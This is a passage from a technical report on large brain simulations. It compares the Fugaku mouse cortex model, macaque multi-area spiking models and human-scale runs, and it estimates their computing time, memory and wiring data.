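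Even passive branches make the combined effect of two inputs depend on where they arrive, which a point neuron can't do. Suppose an excitatory synapse drives the voltage towards 0 millivolts and the branch rests at −70. The first input is driven by a difference of 70 millivolts. If it raises the branch to −50, a second input at the same place is driven by only 50, so its current is 29% smaller. Two inputs on one branch therefore have less effect than the same two on separate branches. In real cortical neurons, however, channels in the branches can give two inputs that arrive together more effect than the sum of their separate effects, which a model with channels only near the soma would not reproduce.

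The Allen Institute's *Perisomatic Single Neurons* describes how researchers fitted the cell models. They recorded from individual neurons in tissue samples and reconstructed each cell's shape. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best of many trial settings, then searched for ion channel densities that reproduced the cell's response to a current step of one size. The researchers tested the finished model by giving it all the other stimuli they had applied to the real cell and comparing the responses. This is a better test than most brain models get, because it uses data that the fitting did not. But it tests cells one at a time, outside a living brain, and the recorded mouse cells came from visual cortex. Copies of visual neurons therefore probably represent cells in the regions that handle sound, touch and movement.

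The wiring is much less certain. *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (University of Electro-Communications, 2025) says the team drew on the Allen Connectivity Atlas. Researchers made this atlas by injecting a fluorescent tracer into one place in a mouse's brain, imaging where the labelled axons went, and repeating the procedure for many other places. This shows how strongly one region projects to another, but not which cells connect. With 86 regions there are 7,396 possible pairs, counting both directions and each region's connections to itself. Even if the atlas gave a reliable strength for every pair, each value would have to account for about 3.5 million of the model's synapses. Data on cell types can divide these synapses further, but most of the remaining detail is set at random.

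The released version of Neulite also places each synapse at a random location on a neuron's branches. If the Fugaku version did the same, the model gained less from its detailed cell shapes than it might have. An inhibitory synapse near the soma can block signals from a whole branch, while one at the branch's tip affects little beyond its immediate neighbours.

Compared with IBM's run, the Fugaku model has about the same number of neurons and only half as many synapses:

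| | IBM, 2007 | Fugaku, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 8 million | 9 million |
| Synapses | 50 billion | 26 billion |
| Synapses per neuron | 6,300 | 2,900 |
| Cell model | point neuron | hundreds of compartments |
| Wiring | synthetic pattern | statistical, based on atlas data |
| Plasticity | yes | no |
| Slowdown factor | 10 | at most 32 |

Fugaku is roughly 40,000 times as fast as the machine IBM used. Nearly all of that extra speed went toward simulating the cells in more detail, and the network was no larger.

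### Where the computing time went

Simulating one second took at most 32 seconds on almost the entire machine. Arkhipov told GeekWire that very detailed models, including much smaller ones, often run thousands of times slower than real time, so this is fast for such a detailed model.

In a separate benchmark, the team measured 7.13 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 152,064 of Fugaku's 158,976 nodes (linked computers). Fugaku reaches 442 × 10^15 FLOP/s on the standard test for ranking supercomputers, so the benchmark ran at about 1.7% of the speed those nodes can reach. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites slightly different figures for the Fugaku work, 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 145,728 nodes, which would raise the share to 1.8%.

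Some causes of such a low share affect any spiking network. Feng and colleagues explain that the links between nodes reach full capacity only with messages of several kilobytes. In their simulations, the average message was 357 bytes, enough to use about 4% of a link's bandwidth. Scattered memory access also slows spike delivery. Their network of point neurons, run on a different supercomputer, reached about 1% of that machine's peak speed.

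These causes probably explain less of the result on Fugaku. If neurons fire three times per second, 26 billion synapses make 78 billion deliveries per simulated second. Fugaku spread these over 150,000 nodes and 32 seconds, so each node made only about 16,000 deliveries per second, whereas a single graphics card can make nearly a billion.

A more likely problem is that the team had spread the network very thinly. The nodes in the benchmark have about 7 million processing cores, so each core gets only one or two of the 9 million neurons. Every core has to finish its cells before the processors can exchange spikes, so a core with one small neuron must wait for a core with two large ones. The cells are also awkward to compute because neighbouring compartments affect each other's voltages, so programs usually solve for a whole cell together, working from the tips of the branches to the soma and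 back. Fugaku's vector instructions, which process several numbers at once, work best on long lists of independent calculations. Neulite uses those instructions, but a branching cell provides fewer such lists than a typical engineering problem would.

The run also tests estimates made from equations. The operation counts used earlier for the Hodgkin-Huxley model add up to 69 per compartment per 0.1-millisecond step. For 9 million neurons with 300 compartments each, that makes about 1.9 × 10^15 operations per simulated second. Fugaku at full speed would finish them in about 4 milliseconds. The actual run took up to 32 seconds, more than 7,000 times as long.

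The low share of peak speed accounts for a factor of about 60, if the cortex run was as efficient as the benchmark. The remaining factor of more than 100 must come mostly from arithmetic that the estimate omits. The extra channel types, the calcium levels and the 2,900 synaptic currents in each cell all add operations, as would shorter time steps, if the team used them. How much each contributes is unclear. This operation count gives a lower limit for a detailed model, and a machine with ten times that computing power may still be far too slow.

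The team used all of Fugaku for its speed, not its memory. Fugaku has about 5 petabytes of memory, and even at 100 bytes per synapse, the model's synapses would need only 2.6 terabytes, less than a thousandth of the total. A much smaller computer could hold the same model but would run it more slowly.

### What the simulated cortex did

An animation from the Allen Institute shows the model in a resting state, with neurons flashing as they fire. The model has no body, eyes or task. Arkhipov told GeekWire that it also lacks a detailed representation of sensory input, plasticity and neuromodulators. The released version of Neulite accepts only a constant current as outside input, which can keep a network active but can't represent a moving image or a touch on a whisker.

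Resting activity is a weak test of a brain model because a modeller can usually get plausible average firing rates from a random network by adjusting the constant current and the balance between excitation and inhibition. A stronger test would be to activate one group of cells in the model, predict how other regions respond, and then repeat the experiment in mice. Arkhipov warned GeekWire that a model can run successfully and still be incomplete or wrong.

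Adding the missing plasticity is limited more by data than by computing power. IBM included a plasticity rule in 2007, on a machine with a terabyte of memory. Storing eight more bytes per synapse would take about 200 gigabytes on Fugaku, which has ample spare memory. It is harder to choose the right rule for each kind of connection. Arkhipov says plasticity, neuromodulation and sensory input all need much more data than exist now, though modellers could try approximations in the meantime.

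The two institutions hope to use the model to study diseases such as epilepsy and Alzheimer's. Epilepsy seems more realistic. A seizure lasts seconds to minutes, and simulating one minute would take about half an hour. The seizure's route through the cortex may also depend mainly on which regions connect strongly, and the atlas contains that information. Alzheimer's disease develops over months or years in a mouse and involves changes to synapses that this model keeps fixed. Researchers could delete some synapses and see how the activity changes, but they would have to choose the damage themselves, and the model could not show how it arose.

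Speed would be a problem even with better data. At this slowdown, fitting a model with the thousand passes over an hour of recordings assumed earlier would take Fugaku more than three and a half years. The Allen Institute avoided such long runs for single cells by fitting each cell to its own recordings. No similar shortcut exists for properties of the whole network, such as the waves of activity that travel across the cortex, although researchers could fit smaller patches first.

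### Real time and the rest of the brain

Running the cortex in real time would take 32 times as much speed. The whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons and the cortex about 10 million, which multiplies the load by another seven. If the computing grew in proportion to both, a real-time mouse brain at this level of detail would need

32 × 7 = 224

times as much speed as Fugaku supplied. That is about 57 machines like the American supercomputer El Capitan.

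The factor of seven is too high because most of the neurons outside the cortex are unusually small. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has around 40 million of the mouse's neurons. Nearly all are granule cells, which have a few short branches and typically receive about four main inputs. They don't need hundreds of compartments. Suppose a granule cell needs 10 compartments and every other neuron needs 300:

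| | Neurons | Compartments each | Total compartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex | 10 million | 300 | 3.0 billion |
| Cerebellum | 40 million | 10 | 0.4 billion |
| Everything else | 20 million | 300 | 6.0 billion |
| Whole brain | 70 million | | 9.4 billion |

By this count, simulating the whole brain takes only about three times as much computing as simulating the cortex, and running it in real time would take about 100 times Fugaku's speed instead of 224 times. The figure of 10 is a guess, but doubling it would raise the total by only 4%. The other guess matters more, because nobody has fitted detailed models to most of the 20 million neurons in the last group.

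The cerebellum also adds many synapses. Its granule cells send axons to the mouse's roughly 200,000 Purkinje cells, each of which receives on the order of 100,000 synapses. The total is about 20 billion, nearly as many as in the entire Fugaku model. Purkinje cells would also be hard to divide evenly among processors. Each has dozens of times as many synapses as a typical cell in the cortex model, so the other cores would have to wait for any core that simulated one.

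Despite the factor of 32, running 32 Fugakus side by side would not reach real time, because each core already simulates only one or two neurons and extra cores would soon have no neurons to simulate. To go much faster, programmers would need faster cores or would have to split single neurons across several cores, which would then have to exchange voltages at every time step. They could also use the existing cores more efficiently. The benchmark used less than 2% of the machine's speed, so better software might help more than a larger machine would.

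Adding the rest of the brain is easier in this respect, because the extra neurons can be assigned to additional cores. A team could probably simulate the whole mouse brain at close to the present slowdown on a machine a few times larger than Fugaku, if communication did not slow the simulation much.

### A cubic millimetre of measured wiring

The best information on how mouse neurons connect comes from the MICrONS project, which mapped a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. Princeton University (2025), one of the institutions involved, reports that software traced the cells and that people have checked much of its work and are still checking. The project also recorded the activity of many of the neurons in the living mouse, so researchers can compare a cell's wiring with its responses.

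The cube has about 120,000 neurons, fewer than a fly's brain, and makes up about 1/400 of the mouse brain's volume. Modellers can use it to correct their rules for generating connections, though it can't supply the wiring for a whole cortex. Software detected 523 million synapses in the cube, or about 4,400 per neuron, compared with 2,900 in the Fugaku model. If each synapse in the model represents a single contact, the model has about a third too few, at least for visual cortex.

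The map also records where on each cell's branches the synapses lie. A program could use these locations to place synapses as they occur in real tissue instead of at random, which would add no computing work to the simulation itself. Princeton University also describes findings about which connections particular cell types tend to form, and modellers could turn these into separate connection probabilities. They would have to assume that other parts of the cortex follow the same rules, because the map covers only one cube of tissue from one mouse.

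Modellers could also simulate the cube itself, using its measured wiring. The cube has about a seventy-fifth as many neurons as the Fugaku model, so at the same level of detail, and if the load shrank in proportion, it would still need a little under half of Fugaku to run in real time. Point neurons would need far less computing power, since a single graphics card can run a circuit of comparable size. But many of the cube's synapses belong to axons that enter from outside, and the map doesn't show when those axons fired. Modellers would have to invent those spikes, and with so much invented input, they would find it hard to tell errors in the model from errors in the input. A fly brain has the same problem only where sensory nerves and the nerve cord connect to it.

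The MICrONS researchers have also built "digital twins" of the mouse's visual system, which are artificial neural networks trained on the recordings to predict how neurons respond to new images. The Fugaku model can't yet do this because it lacks detailed visual input. In the terms used here, however, the twins are simulations, while the Fugaku model is an attempt at emulation that nobody has yet shown to match the brain.

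### Plans for a whole mouse

The Allen Institute quotes Arkhipov as saying that the team is moving from single brain areas to "simulating the entire brain of the mouse". He says a long-term goal is to model whole brains, eventually including human ones. Tadashi Yamazaki of the University of Electro-Communications, who led the Japanese side of the Fugaku work, has a related project that runs from September 2024 to March 2030, according to his university profile. Brain/MINDS 2.0, a Japanese brain research programme, funds it. The project aims to develop ways of scaling circuit models across species and levels of detail, as steps towards a digital human brain built from the bottom up.

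Neither plan requires a complete mouse connectome first. The modellers can extend the same method to other regions, using the tracing atlas for the wiring and adding data as they become available. The resulting model would have as many neurons as a whole mouse brain, though its wiring would still be statistical.

They would also need new kinds of cell models. The released version of Neulite supports only perisomatic neuron models, which the Allen Institute fitted to cells from the cortex. Purkinje cells, for example, produce calcium spikes in their branches, so a model with ion channels only near the soma would leave out those spikes.

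## The macaque: models of a primate cortex and the wiring they assume

The standard spiking model of a macaque's cortex has 4.13 million leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. It has less than half as many neurons as the mouse cortex model that ran on Fugaku. Schmidt, Bakker and colleagues (2018) used it in *A multi-scale layer-resolved spiking network model of resting-state dynamics* to study how the areas of the visual cortex influence one another. Later teams have run it on hardware ranging from a single graphics card to a supercomputer.

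### Thirty-two square millimetres of cortex

The model covers 32 areas in one hemisphere, from V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, to the frontal eye field, which helps direct the gaze. It represents each area as a patch with one square millimetre of surface and the full depth of the cortex. *Fast Simulation of a Multi-Area Spiking Network Model of Macaque Cortex* (Tiddia, Golosio and colleagues, 2022) explains that the patches are this small to keep the model to a manageable size.

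A macaque's brain has about 6.4 billion neurons, so the model has roughly 0.065% as many. It has about 0.1% as many synapses as the brain if the brain's total is 24 trillion, and up to 0.6% if the sparser estimates from electron microscopy apply to the whole brain. The Fugaku mouse model had more neurons and slightly more synapses than this one. "Macaque" therefore refers to the source of much of the data, not to the amount of computing needed.

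Schmidt and colleagues could have covered more cortex by giving each neuron fewer synapses, as many earlier modellers did. That would have changed how the network behaves. If a neuron has K inputs, each with weight J and firing at random r times per second, then the mean and variance of what it receives scale as

mean ∝ K · J · r, variance ∝ K · J² · r

With a tenth of the inputs, each ten times as strong, the mean input stays the same but its variance is ten times as large. A modeller can preserve both the mean and the variance by raising the weights less and adding a constant current, but the correlations between neurons are much harder to preserve. Lober, Diesmann and Kunkel (2026) point out in *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks* that these correlations matter for learning, because many plasticity rules depend on which neurons fire together.

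Because the model includes only small patches of cortex, about 35% of the 9,500 inputs to an average neuron come from places it leaves out, such as the rest of the same area or the thalamus. The program replaces these with random spikes at 10 per second per input, or about 33,000 per neuron per second. If the modelled neurons fire 2.5 times per second, the other 65% of inputs supply only about 15,000, so about two-thirds of the spikes that reach a typical neuron are random.

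### Where the connections come from

Within each patch, the wiring follows the Potjans-Diesmann circuit, whose statistics come from rats and cats. Schmidt and colleagues adjusted it to each area's thickness and cell density. For the connections between areas they had data from macaques, mostly counts of labelled cells from tracing experiments. They worked in four steps:

1. They connected two areas if a database of published tracing studies, or a newer set of tracing experiments, reported a link.
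2. They set the number of synapses from the share of labelled cells. Where nobody had measured this, they estimated it from the distance between the areas, because connections thin out exponentially with distance.
3. They divided the synapses among the cortical layers, again using measurements where these existed and a fitted curve where they did not.
4. They assigned the synapses in each layer to cell types according to how much of each type's branches lie there, using reconstructed cells from cats.

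The program then picked the individual cells at random. The model's 254 populations of neurons form 64,516 possible pairs, with an average of about 375,000 synapses per pair. This is finer than the Fugaku model's roughly 3.5 million synapses per pair of regions, although many of the values are estimates.

Schmidt and colleagues assumed that the density of synapses is the same in every area, which directly affects the computing load. Because the density of neurons falls from V1 towards higher areas, the average number of inputs per neuron rises from 3,950 in V1 to 14,000 in area TH. Electron microscopy suggests that macaque cells have two to five times fewer synapses than mouse cells. The mapped cube of mouse cortex has 4,400 synapses per neuron, so macaque V1 would have 900 to 2,200. The model may therefore have two to four times too many synapses in V1, although the comparison is rough because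 it mixes methods and layers.

With this initial wiring, excitatory cells in the two deepest layers were nearly silent, and a small increase in their outside input caused runaway firing throughout the network. The team used a mean-field theory, a set of equations for the average firing rates of populations, to find which connections mattered most for stability. They then changed those connections within the uncertainty of the anatomical data, altering a population's number of inputs by 11.3% on average.

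Nobody had good data on the strength of the synapses between areas, so the team multiplied those strengths by a factor χ and tried different values. With χ at 1, activity was steady and the areas barely influenced one another. At 1.9, the firing in V1 resembled recordings from a real monkey. At 2 and above, the network eventually went into runaway firing. A 5% increase in χ can therefore push the macaque model into runaway firing, whereas changing the strength of a contact by 30% in the fly model barely affected its predictions about feeding.

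The recordings were also limited to 140 neurons in the V1 of one lightly anaesthetised monkey, over 15 minutes without visual stimulation. Schmidt and colleagues also compared the model's correlations between areas with brain scans of six monkeys, and found that they matched best at intermediate values of χ. These are better tests than checking that a network settles into plausible firing rates. But Lober and colleagues, one of whom helped build the model, note that nothing in it explains why χ should have the value that works, and that some areas still fire too synchronously.

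A model can also match statistics like these without getting individual cells right. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025), which reviews a decade of work on the Potjans-Diesmann circuit, reports that mean-field theory can reproduce the averages and correlations of the circuit's population activity without modeling individual neurons. A match with recordings therefore supports the wiring between populations, but it is weak evidence about which cell connects to which, and the program drew those connections at random.

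### Regenerating connections instead of storing them

Schmidt and colleagues ran the model on 1,024 nodes of JUQUEEN, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany. Building the network took about 5 minutes, and each simulated second took about 12 minutes, roughly 720 times slower than real time. Their longest run, of 100.5 simulated seconds, would have taken about 20 hours. Each node used about 2 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 2 terabytes, or 85 bytes per synapse. Even at the minimum of eight bytes each, the synapses would need 194 gigabytes, twelve times the memory of one of the 16-gigabyte V100 cards that later ran the model.

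In 2021, James Knight and Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex fitted the model onto a single graphics card by storing almost none of its synapses. Their method, procedural connectivity, works because a computer generates "random" numbers by applying a fixed rule over and over, starting from a number called a seed. If the rule is "multiply by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16", a seed of 7 always gives 6, 1, 8, 11 and so on. Real generators use far larger numbers, but they too give the same sequence whenever they start from the same seed.

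Suppose a neuron connects to each cell in some population with probability p. In its simplest form, the method works as follows:

1. The program gives every neuron its own seed, which it can calculate from the neuron's number.
2. When the neuron fires, the program starts the generator from that seed.
3. It draws a number r between 0 and 1 and turns it into a gap, ln(r)/ln(1 − p), rounded up. If the gap is 7, the first target is the seventh cell in the population.
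4. It draws the weight and delay of that connection from the same generator and delivers the spike.
5. It draws another gap to find the next target, and continues to the end of the population.
6. It discards the list. The next time the neuron fires, the same seed produces the same targets, weights and delays.

The remaining memory mainly holds the state of the neurons and the spikes in transit. The longest average delay between two areas is about 25 milliseconds. If the program keeps a four-byte slot per neuron for every 0.1-millisecond step of the next 50 milliseconds, each neuron needs 2,000 bytes and the whole model about 8 gigabytes. In exchange, the card does more arithmetic, which suits graphics cards because they have limited memory but plenty of spare computing capacity. At 2.5 spikes per neuron per second, the model makes 60 billion deliveries per simulated second, and each one now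 needs three random numbers.

### When the wiring has to be stored

The probabilities and the seeds describe random wiring completely. A connectome has no such short description, but we can work out the least memory that its targets would take. Choosing K targets among N neurons takes about

K · log₂(eN/K) bits

where e is 2.718. For the macaque model, with 4.13 million neurons and about 5,900 simulated synapses per neuron, this comes to 11 bits per synapse, or 33 gigabytes in all. For a whole macaque brain it is 22 bits per synapse, or about 67 terabytes. Real wiring has regularities that a clever program could use to compress it further. On the other hand, these figures leave out weights and delays, and a program that had to decompress its wiring at every spike would be slow.

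Learning causes a separate problem, even if the original wiring was random, because the generator can only reproduce a synapse's starting weight. Once a synapse has grown stronger, the program has to store its new weight. If only a few synapses changed, the program could keep a list of exceptions, but under most plasticity rules any synapse can change whenever its neurons fire.

Like the earlier estimates, the table uses 8 bytes per synapse for a fixed weight, 16 if the synapse's strength also varies over fractions of a second, and 24 if long-term plasticity is added.

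| | Visual cortex model | Whole macaque brain |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 24.2 billion | 24 trillion |
| Fixed measured wiring | 194 GB | 190 TB |
| With short-term changes | 387 GB | 380 TB |
| With long-term plasticity as well | 581 GB | 580 TB |

A version of the visual cortex model that could learn would need eight H100 cards to store its synapses, and a whole macaque brain would need about 7,200. The whole brain's synapses would take up about a tenth of El Capitan's memory. If the lower synapse counts from electron microscopy are right, the memory needed for the whole brain drops to between 96 and 240 terabytes.

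Senk and colleagues point out that when the Potjans-Diesmann circuit is used as a benchmark, a programmer can replace all the weights between two populations with a single value, generate the connections as they are needed, and still get the right statistics. Such a program needs much less memory than one that could support learning, so Senk and colleagues ask teams either to use software that could treat every weight as a variable or to state that theirs can't.

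### Thirty-two graphics cards

Tiddia and colleagues went back to storing the synapses and spread the model over 32 V100 cards, one for each area. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) reports new timings of that software alongside a newer version. The average slowdown factor was 16.0 for the older version and 15.0 for the newer one, a difference within the variation between runs. Both are nearly 50 times as fast as JUQUEEN, so a run that would have taken 20 hours in 2018 takes about 25 minutes.

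The improvement in the 2025 work was to cut the time needed to build the network from 686 seconds, longer than it took to simulate 40 seconds of activity, to 55.5 seconds. The older software made the connections on ordinary processors and then copied them to the graphics cards. The new version makes them on the cards, using a method closely related to procedural connectivity. When a neuron on one card has targets on another, both cards need a record of the connection. Golosio and colleagues give each pair of cards a shared random seed, so both generate the same list of sending neurons and neither has to transmit it.

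That trick also depends on random wiring. With a connectome, the program would have to read the connections from a file and distribute them, and the paper lists efficient routines for this as future work.

The model can now run on as few as eight newer 64-gigabyte A100 cards if several areas share each card. Eight A100s have 512 gigabytes in total, the same as 32 V100s, but they run the model more slowly. The model ran about as fast on 32 A100s as on 32 V100s, and Golosio and colleagues attribute the limit on speed to communication between nodes.

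Comparing the macaque model with a single patch gives a rough idea of how much linking the patches slows the simulation. In the timings that Senk and colleagues collected, one V100 ran the Potjans-Diesmann circuit 1.8 times slower than real time. An average area of the macaque model has 2.5 times as many synapses, so scaling by synapse count would give a factor of about 4.6. The measured factor was 15. The remaining threefold difference must come from communication, bursts of synchronous firing and differences between the two simulators, but these figures don't show how much each contributes.

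### Waiting for the slowest node

Lober and colleagues found that, on conventional supercomputers, little of the apparent communication time is spent moving data. Most of it is spent waiting for whichever node is slowest at each exchange.

Simulators like NEST usually assign neurons to nodes in turn, so that every node gets a similar mix. Neighbouring neurons then end up on different nodes, and since the shortest delay between neighbours is 0.1 milliseconds, the nodes must exchange spikes 10,000 times per simulated second. Signals between areas take milliseconds, because they travel up to several centimetres at about 3.5 metres per second. If each node holds one complete area, spikes within an area stay on its node, and the nodes can exchange the spikes between areas a tenth as often.

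This also reduces the waiting, for a statistical reason. Suppose a step takes a node μ seconds on average, with random variation σ, and the slowest of the nodes is typically ξ standard deviations above the average. For S steps with an exchange after every D of them, the total time is

S · μ + S · ξ · σ/√D

A node that is slow in one step is often quicker in the next, so the variation partly cancels out over ten steps. With D = 10, the waiting time should fall by 68%.

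The team tested this on a simplified network of 128 equal areas, with 16.6 million neurons and about 100 billion synapses. Its cells fire at a constant rate and their voltages are not calculated, so it tests only the timing. Waiting time fell by 48%, less than predicted, because a slow node tends to stay slow for thousands of steps. Data exchange time fell by 76%. Delivering spikes took 25% less time because more of each neuron's targets were now together in one node's memory. The slowdown factor dropped from 22.7 to 15.7.

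In the improved version, the nodes spent about 13 of those 15.7 seconds processing their own neurons and spikes. Even with instant communication and no waiting, this network would still run about 13 times slower than real time on the same machine.

The actual macaque model benefited less reliably, because its areas differ in size and activity. Area V2 produces 68% more spikes than the average area, and when one node simulates all of V2, the other nodes wait for it. On SuperMUC-NG, a German supercomputer with 48 processor threads per node in these runs, the V2 node took 24% longer than average and the new scheme barely sped up the simulation. On the newer JURECA-DC, with 128 threads per node, the V2 node took 7% longer than average and the scheme sped up the simulation by 42%. Lober and colleagues propose spreading large areas over several nodes, so that each node holds about the same number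 of neurons. They timed only the model's quiet state, with χ at 1. The synchronous bursts of the more realistic state would make the imbalance worse.

Larger brains may suit this scheme better because their areas are further apart and the delays between them are longer. But most of the benefit comes from the first few steps added between exchanges. In the tests, exchanging spikes less often than every ten steps brought almost no further improvement.

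### Machines with room for a macaque

Golosio and colleagues used a random network, not the macaque model, for the runs on thousands of GPUs mentioned in their paper's title. In this network, any neuron can connect to any other, and each has 11,250 inputs. On 1,024 A100s, it had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, or about 4% of a macaque's neurons and 11% of its synapses.

For larger networks, they tested only whether the network would fit in memory and did not run it. Each of four cards built the share it would hold in a much larger network, and the team measured the memory and time this took. From this they estimated that all of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer with about 13,800 of these cards, could hold 35 trillion synapses. That is more than the 24 trillion estimated for a macaque, but the network would have only half as many neurons. The result is good evidence that existing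 machines have enough memory for a macaque-sized network of point neurons with fixed synapses. The test did not measure a slowdown factor, because the cards exchanged no spikes.

Neuromorphic machines look more impressive if we count only neurons. In August 2025, Zhejiang University in China announced a machine called Darwin Monkey, which reportedly supports 2 billion neurons and over 100 billion synapses. That is nearly a third of a macaque's neurons. But it works out at about

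100 billion / 2 billion = 50 synapses per neuron

whereas a macaque has about 3,700 on average. Measured by synapses, Darwin Monkey has room for 0.4% of a macaque's brain, or a little under half of a mouse's. Its synapses would be enough for about four copies of the visual cortex model.

A network with 50 synapses per neuron would also need much stronger synapses. In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, one spike raises the voltage of its target by about 0.15 millivolts, and the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest, so a resting neuron needs about 100 simultaneous spikes to fire. A neuron with 50 such inputs would not fire even if all of them spiked together. By the variance formula, replacing 5,900 inputs with 50 stronger ones that keep the mean the same makes the variance 118 times as large.

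The machine's two billion neuron circuits become a model of a macaque only when somebody loads them with cell properties and connections taken from macaques. At 3,700 synapses per neuron, the chips would have room for about 27 million neurons, which is still over six times as many as the visual cortex model has. Running a model of that size would be a useful experiment if the hardware allows 3,700 connections to converge on one cell.

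### What a macaque could test

A macaque's visual system resembles a human's in ways that a mouse's does not. Macaques have a fovea, the small part of the retina that gives sharp central vision, and they constantly move their eyes to point it at things. Researchers could use a model that links the visual areas to the frontal eye field to try to predict where a monkey will look and how its gaze changes when one area is silenced. Mice have no fovea, so a successful mouse model would not show whether such predictions are possible.

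Modellers could also use the macaque to test whether wiring rules carry over from one species to another. Lober and colleagues describe the local circuit of the cortex as highly conserved from mice to humans, and the visual cortex model relies on this because it uses circuits from cats and rats in its macaque patches. Modellers could fit the rules to mice, for which they have far more data, then predict activity in a macaque without further adjustment. If the prediction failed, they would know that it was unsafe to carry rules over from macaques to humans in the same way. Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, have already applied the approach to humans.

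Neither test needs a macaque connectome, and the visual cortex model already runs fast enough for many trials of a few seconds each. The main gaps are that the model has no image input, eye movement output or plasticity, and that its patches are too small to represent a whole visual scene.

Sandberg and Bostrom wanted to use the larger mammal in their sequence to test whether an individual's memories and skills survive emulation. A model with statistical wiring can't test this at any scale. A monkey that has learned to recognise a face presumably stores the memory in particular synapses, and a program that draws its connections at random would not reproduce them. The test requires the measured wiring of one trained animal, and at least the 190 terabytes needed to store it.

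## Human scale: what the largest runs included and left out

Since 2012, at least four runs have had most or all of the number of neurons in a human brain, or more. All four used point neurons and generated their wiring from rules, because nobody has mapped a whole human brain's wiring. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain. The runs differ most in the number of synapses per neuron.

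| | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 256 | 1,542 |
| Cerebellum on the K computer | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 79 | 578 |
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 556 | 65 to 119 |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1,160 | not reported |
| JUPITER, projection only | 20 billion | 100 trillion | 5,000 | not run |
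| A human brain | 86 billion | 170 trillion to 1 quadrillion | 2,000 to 12,000 | 1 |

The average number of synapses per neuron differs greatly between parts of the human brain. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons and 164 trillion synapses (±17%), or about 10,000 synapses per neuron, according to the best estimate Zanichelli and colleagues found. The mapped cubic millimetre has a similar ratio, with 150 million synapses and 16,000 neurons. The cerebellum has 69 billion neurons, but nearly all are granule cells with only a few inputs each.

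### Human neuron counts with few synapses

IBM's 2012 run on the Sequoia supercomputer simulated six times as many neurons as a human brain has. The network was a software copy of IBM's TrueNorth chip design, in which each core holds 256 neurons and accepts 256 inputs, so no neuron could have more than 256 synapses. Wang and colleagues call this limit unrealistic. The run showed how far the chip design could be scaled up but provided little evidence about brains.

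The cerebellum model came from the group of Tadashi Yamazaki, who later co-led the mouse cortex work on Fugaku. It ran on 82,944 nodes of the K computer. The group took the number of each cell type from anatomical measurements of the cerebellum's layers, and connected cells with a probability that fell with distance along a bell curve. Each neuron was a leaky integrate-and-fire cell with four kinds of receptor, two excitatory and two inhibitory.

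This cerebellum model's total synapse count may be about right, although its 79 synapses per neuron makes it look the least realistic in the table. A human cerebellum has perhaps 15 to 30 million Purkinje cells, which receive most of its synapses. If each receives 100,000 to 200,000 synapses, the total is between 1.5 and 6 trillion, and the model had 5.4 trillion. The cerebellum was a good choice for an early human-scale run because it contains 80% of the brain's neurons but only about 3% of its synapses, which take up most of the memory in a simulation.

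The group first compared the firing rates of resting cells with experimental data. They then tested the reflex that turns the eyes to follow a moving scene, which the cerebellum helps control. The firing rate of the model's Purkinje cells varied between 50 and 80 spikes per second, within the range of 20 to 100 seen in various animals. That range is so wide that many incorrect models would also pass. Still, the group tested something the cerebellum does, and most large runs have not attempted a test of brain function.

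### The Digital Brain and its match to brain scans

Wenlian Lu and colleagues built the Digital Brain, the model that ran on 14,012 graphics processors. They divided the brain into cubes three millimetres across, called voxels, each of which holds close to a million neurons in the cortex. Three kinds of scan supplied the rest:

- Structural MRI gave the density of neurons in each region.
- Diffusion imaging, which follows the movement of water along bundles of axons, gave the probability of a connection between each pair of voxels. Only 0.72% of the possible pairs were connected.
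- PET scans gave the share of a region's connections that leave it, from about 13% in the cerebellum to 29% in the cortex.

Diffusion imaging can't show which way signals travel along a bundle, or which cells it connects. The program chose individual cells at random.

In the model, neurons in the cortex and the regions beneath it had 1,000 inputs on average, and those in the brainstem and cerebellum had 100. A simulated cortical neuron had about a tenth as many inputs as a real one. The published total of 47.8 trillion synapses fits these averages only if about 44 billion neurons lie in the regions with 1,000 inputs, but in a real brain those regions have around 17 billion. Either the model placed far too many neurons outside the cerebellum, or the published averages and total are based on different ways of counting synapses.

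The graphics processors had 16 gigabytes of memory each, or 224 terabytes in all. That is 4.7 bytes per synapse, well under the eight bytes used in the earlier estimates for a fixed synapse. This fits Golosio and colleagues' statement that the Digital Brain does not store information about individual synapses.

Simulating one second of activity took 65 seconds when neurons fired 7 times per second and 118.8 seconds when they fired 30 times per second. If computing time rises linearly with firing rate, the simulation would still take about 49 seconds with no neurons firing, so lower firing rates would not bring this program close to real time.

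Lu's team limited communication overhead by routing spikes in two stages. Processors in the same group exchange spikes directly, and spikes for another group go through a bridge that forwards them. In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, Wang and Aimone (2024) single out this routing as one of the work's main advances. If all 14,012 processors sent messages directly to one another, there would be 196 million routes. Dividing the processors into 118 groups of about 119, for example, would leave about 1.7 million routes, nearly all within groups.

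The team matched the model to a living brain using functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by a few seconds. They first tuned a smaller network of 200 million neurons. The program simulated its spikes, calculated the resulting blood-oxygen signal, compared that signal with a person's scan, and adjusted the synapse strengths. It then used the results as the starting point for the full model and refined them.

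The person in the scanner looked at pictures and rated them. In the regions that received the model's input, the correlation between the simulated and real signals was above 0.98, with a lag of two time points. Across the cortex it was 0.75. After further training to predict the ratings, the model's predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.655, which accounts for about 43% of the variation in the ratings.

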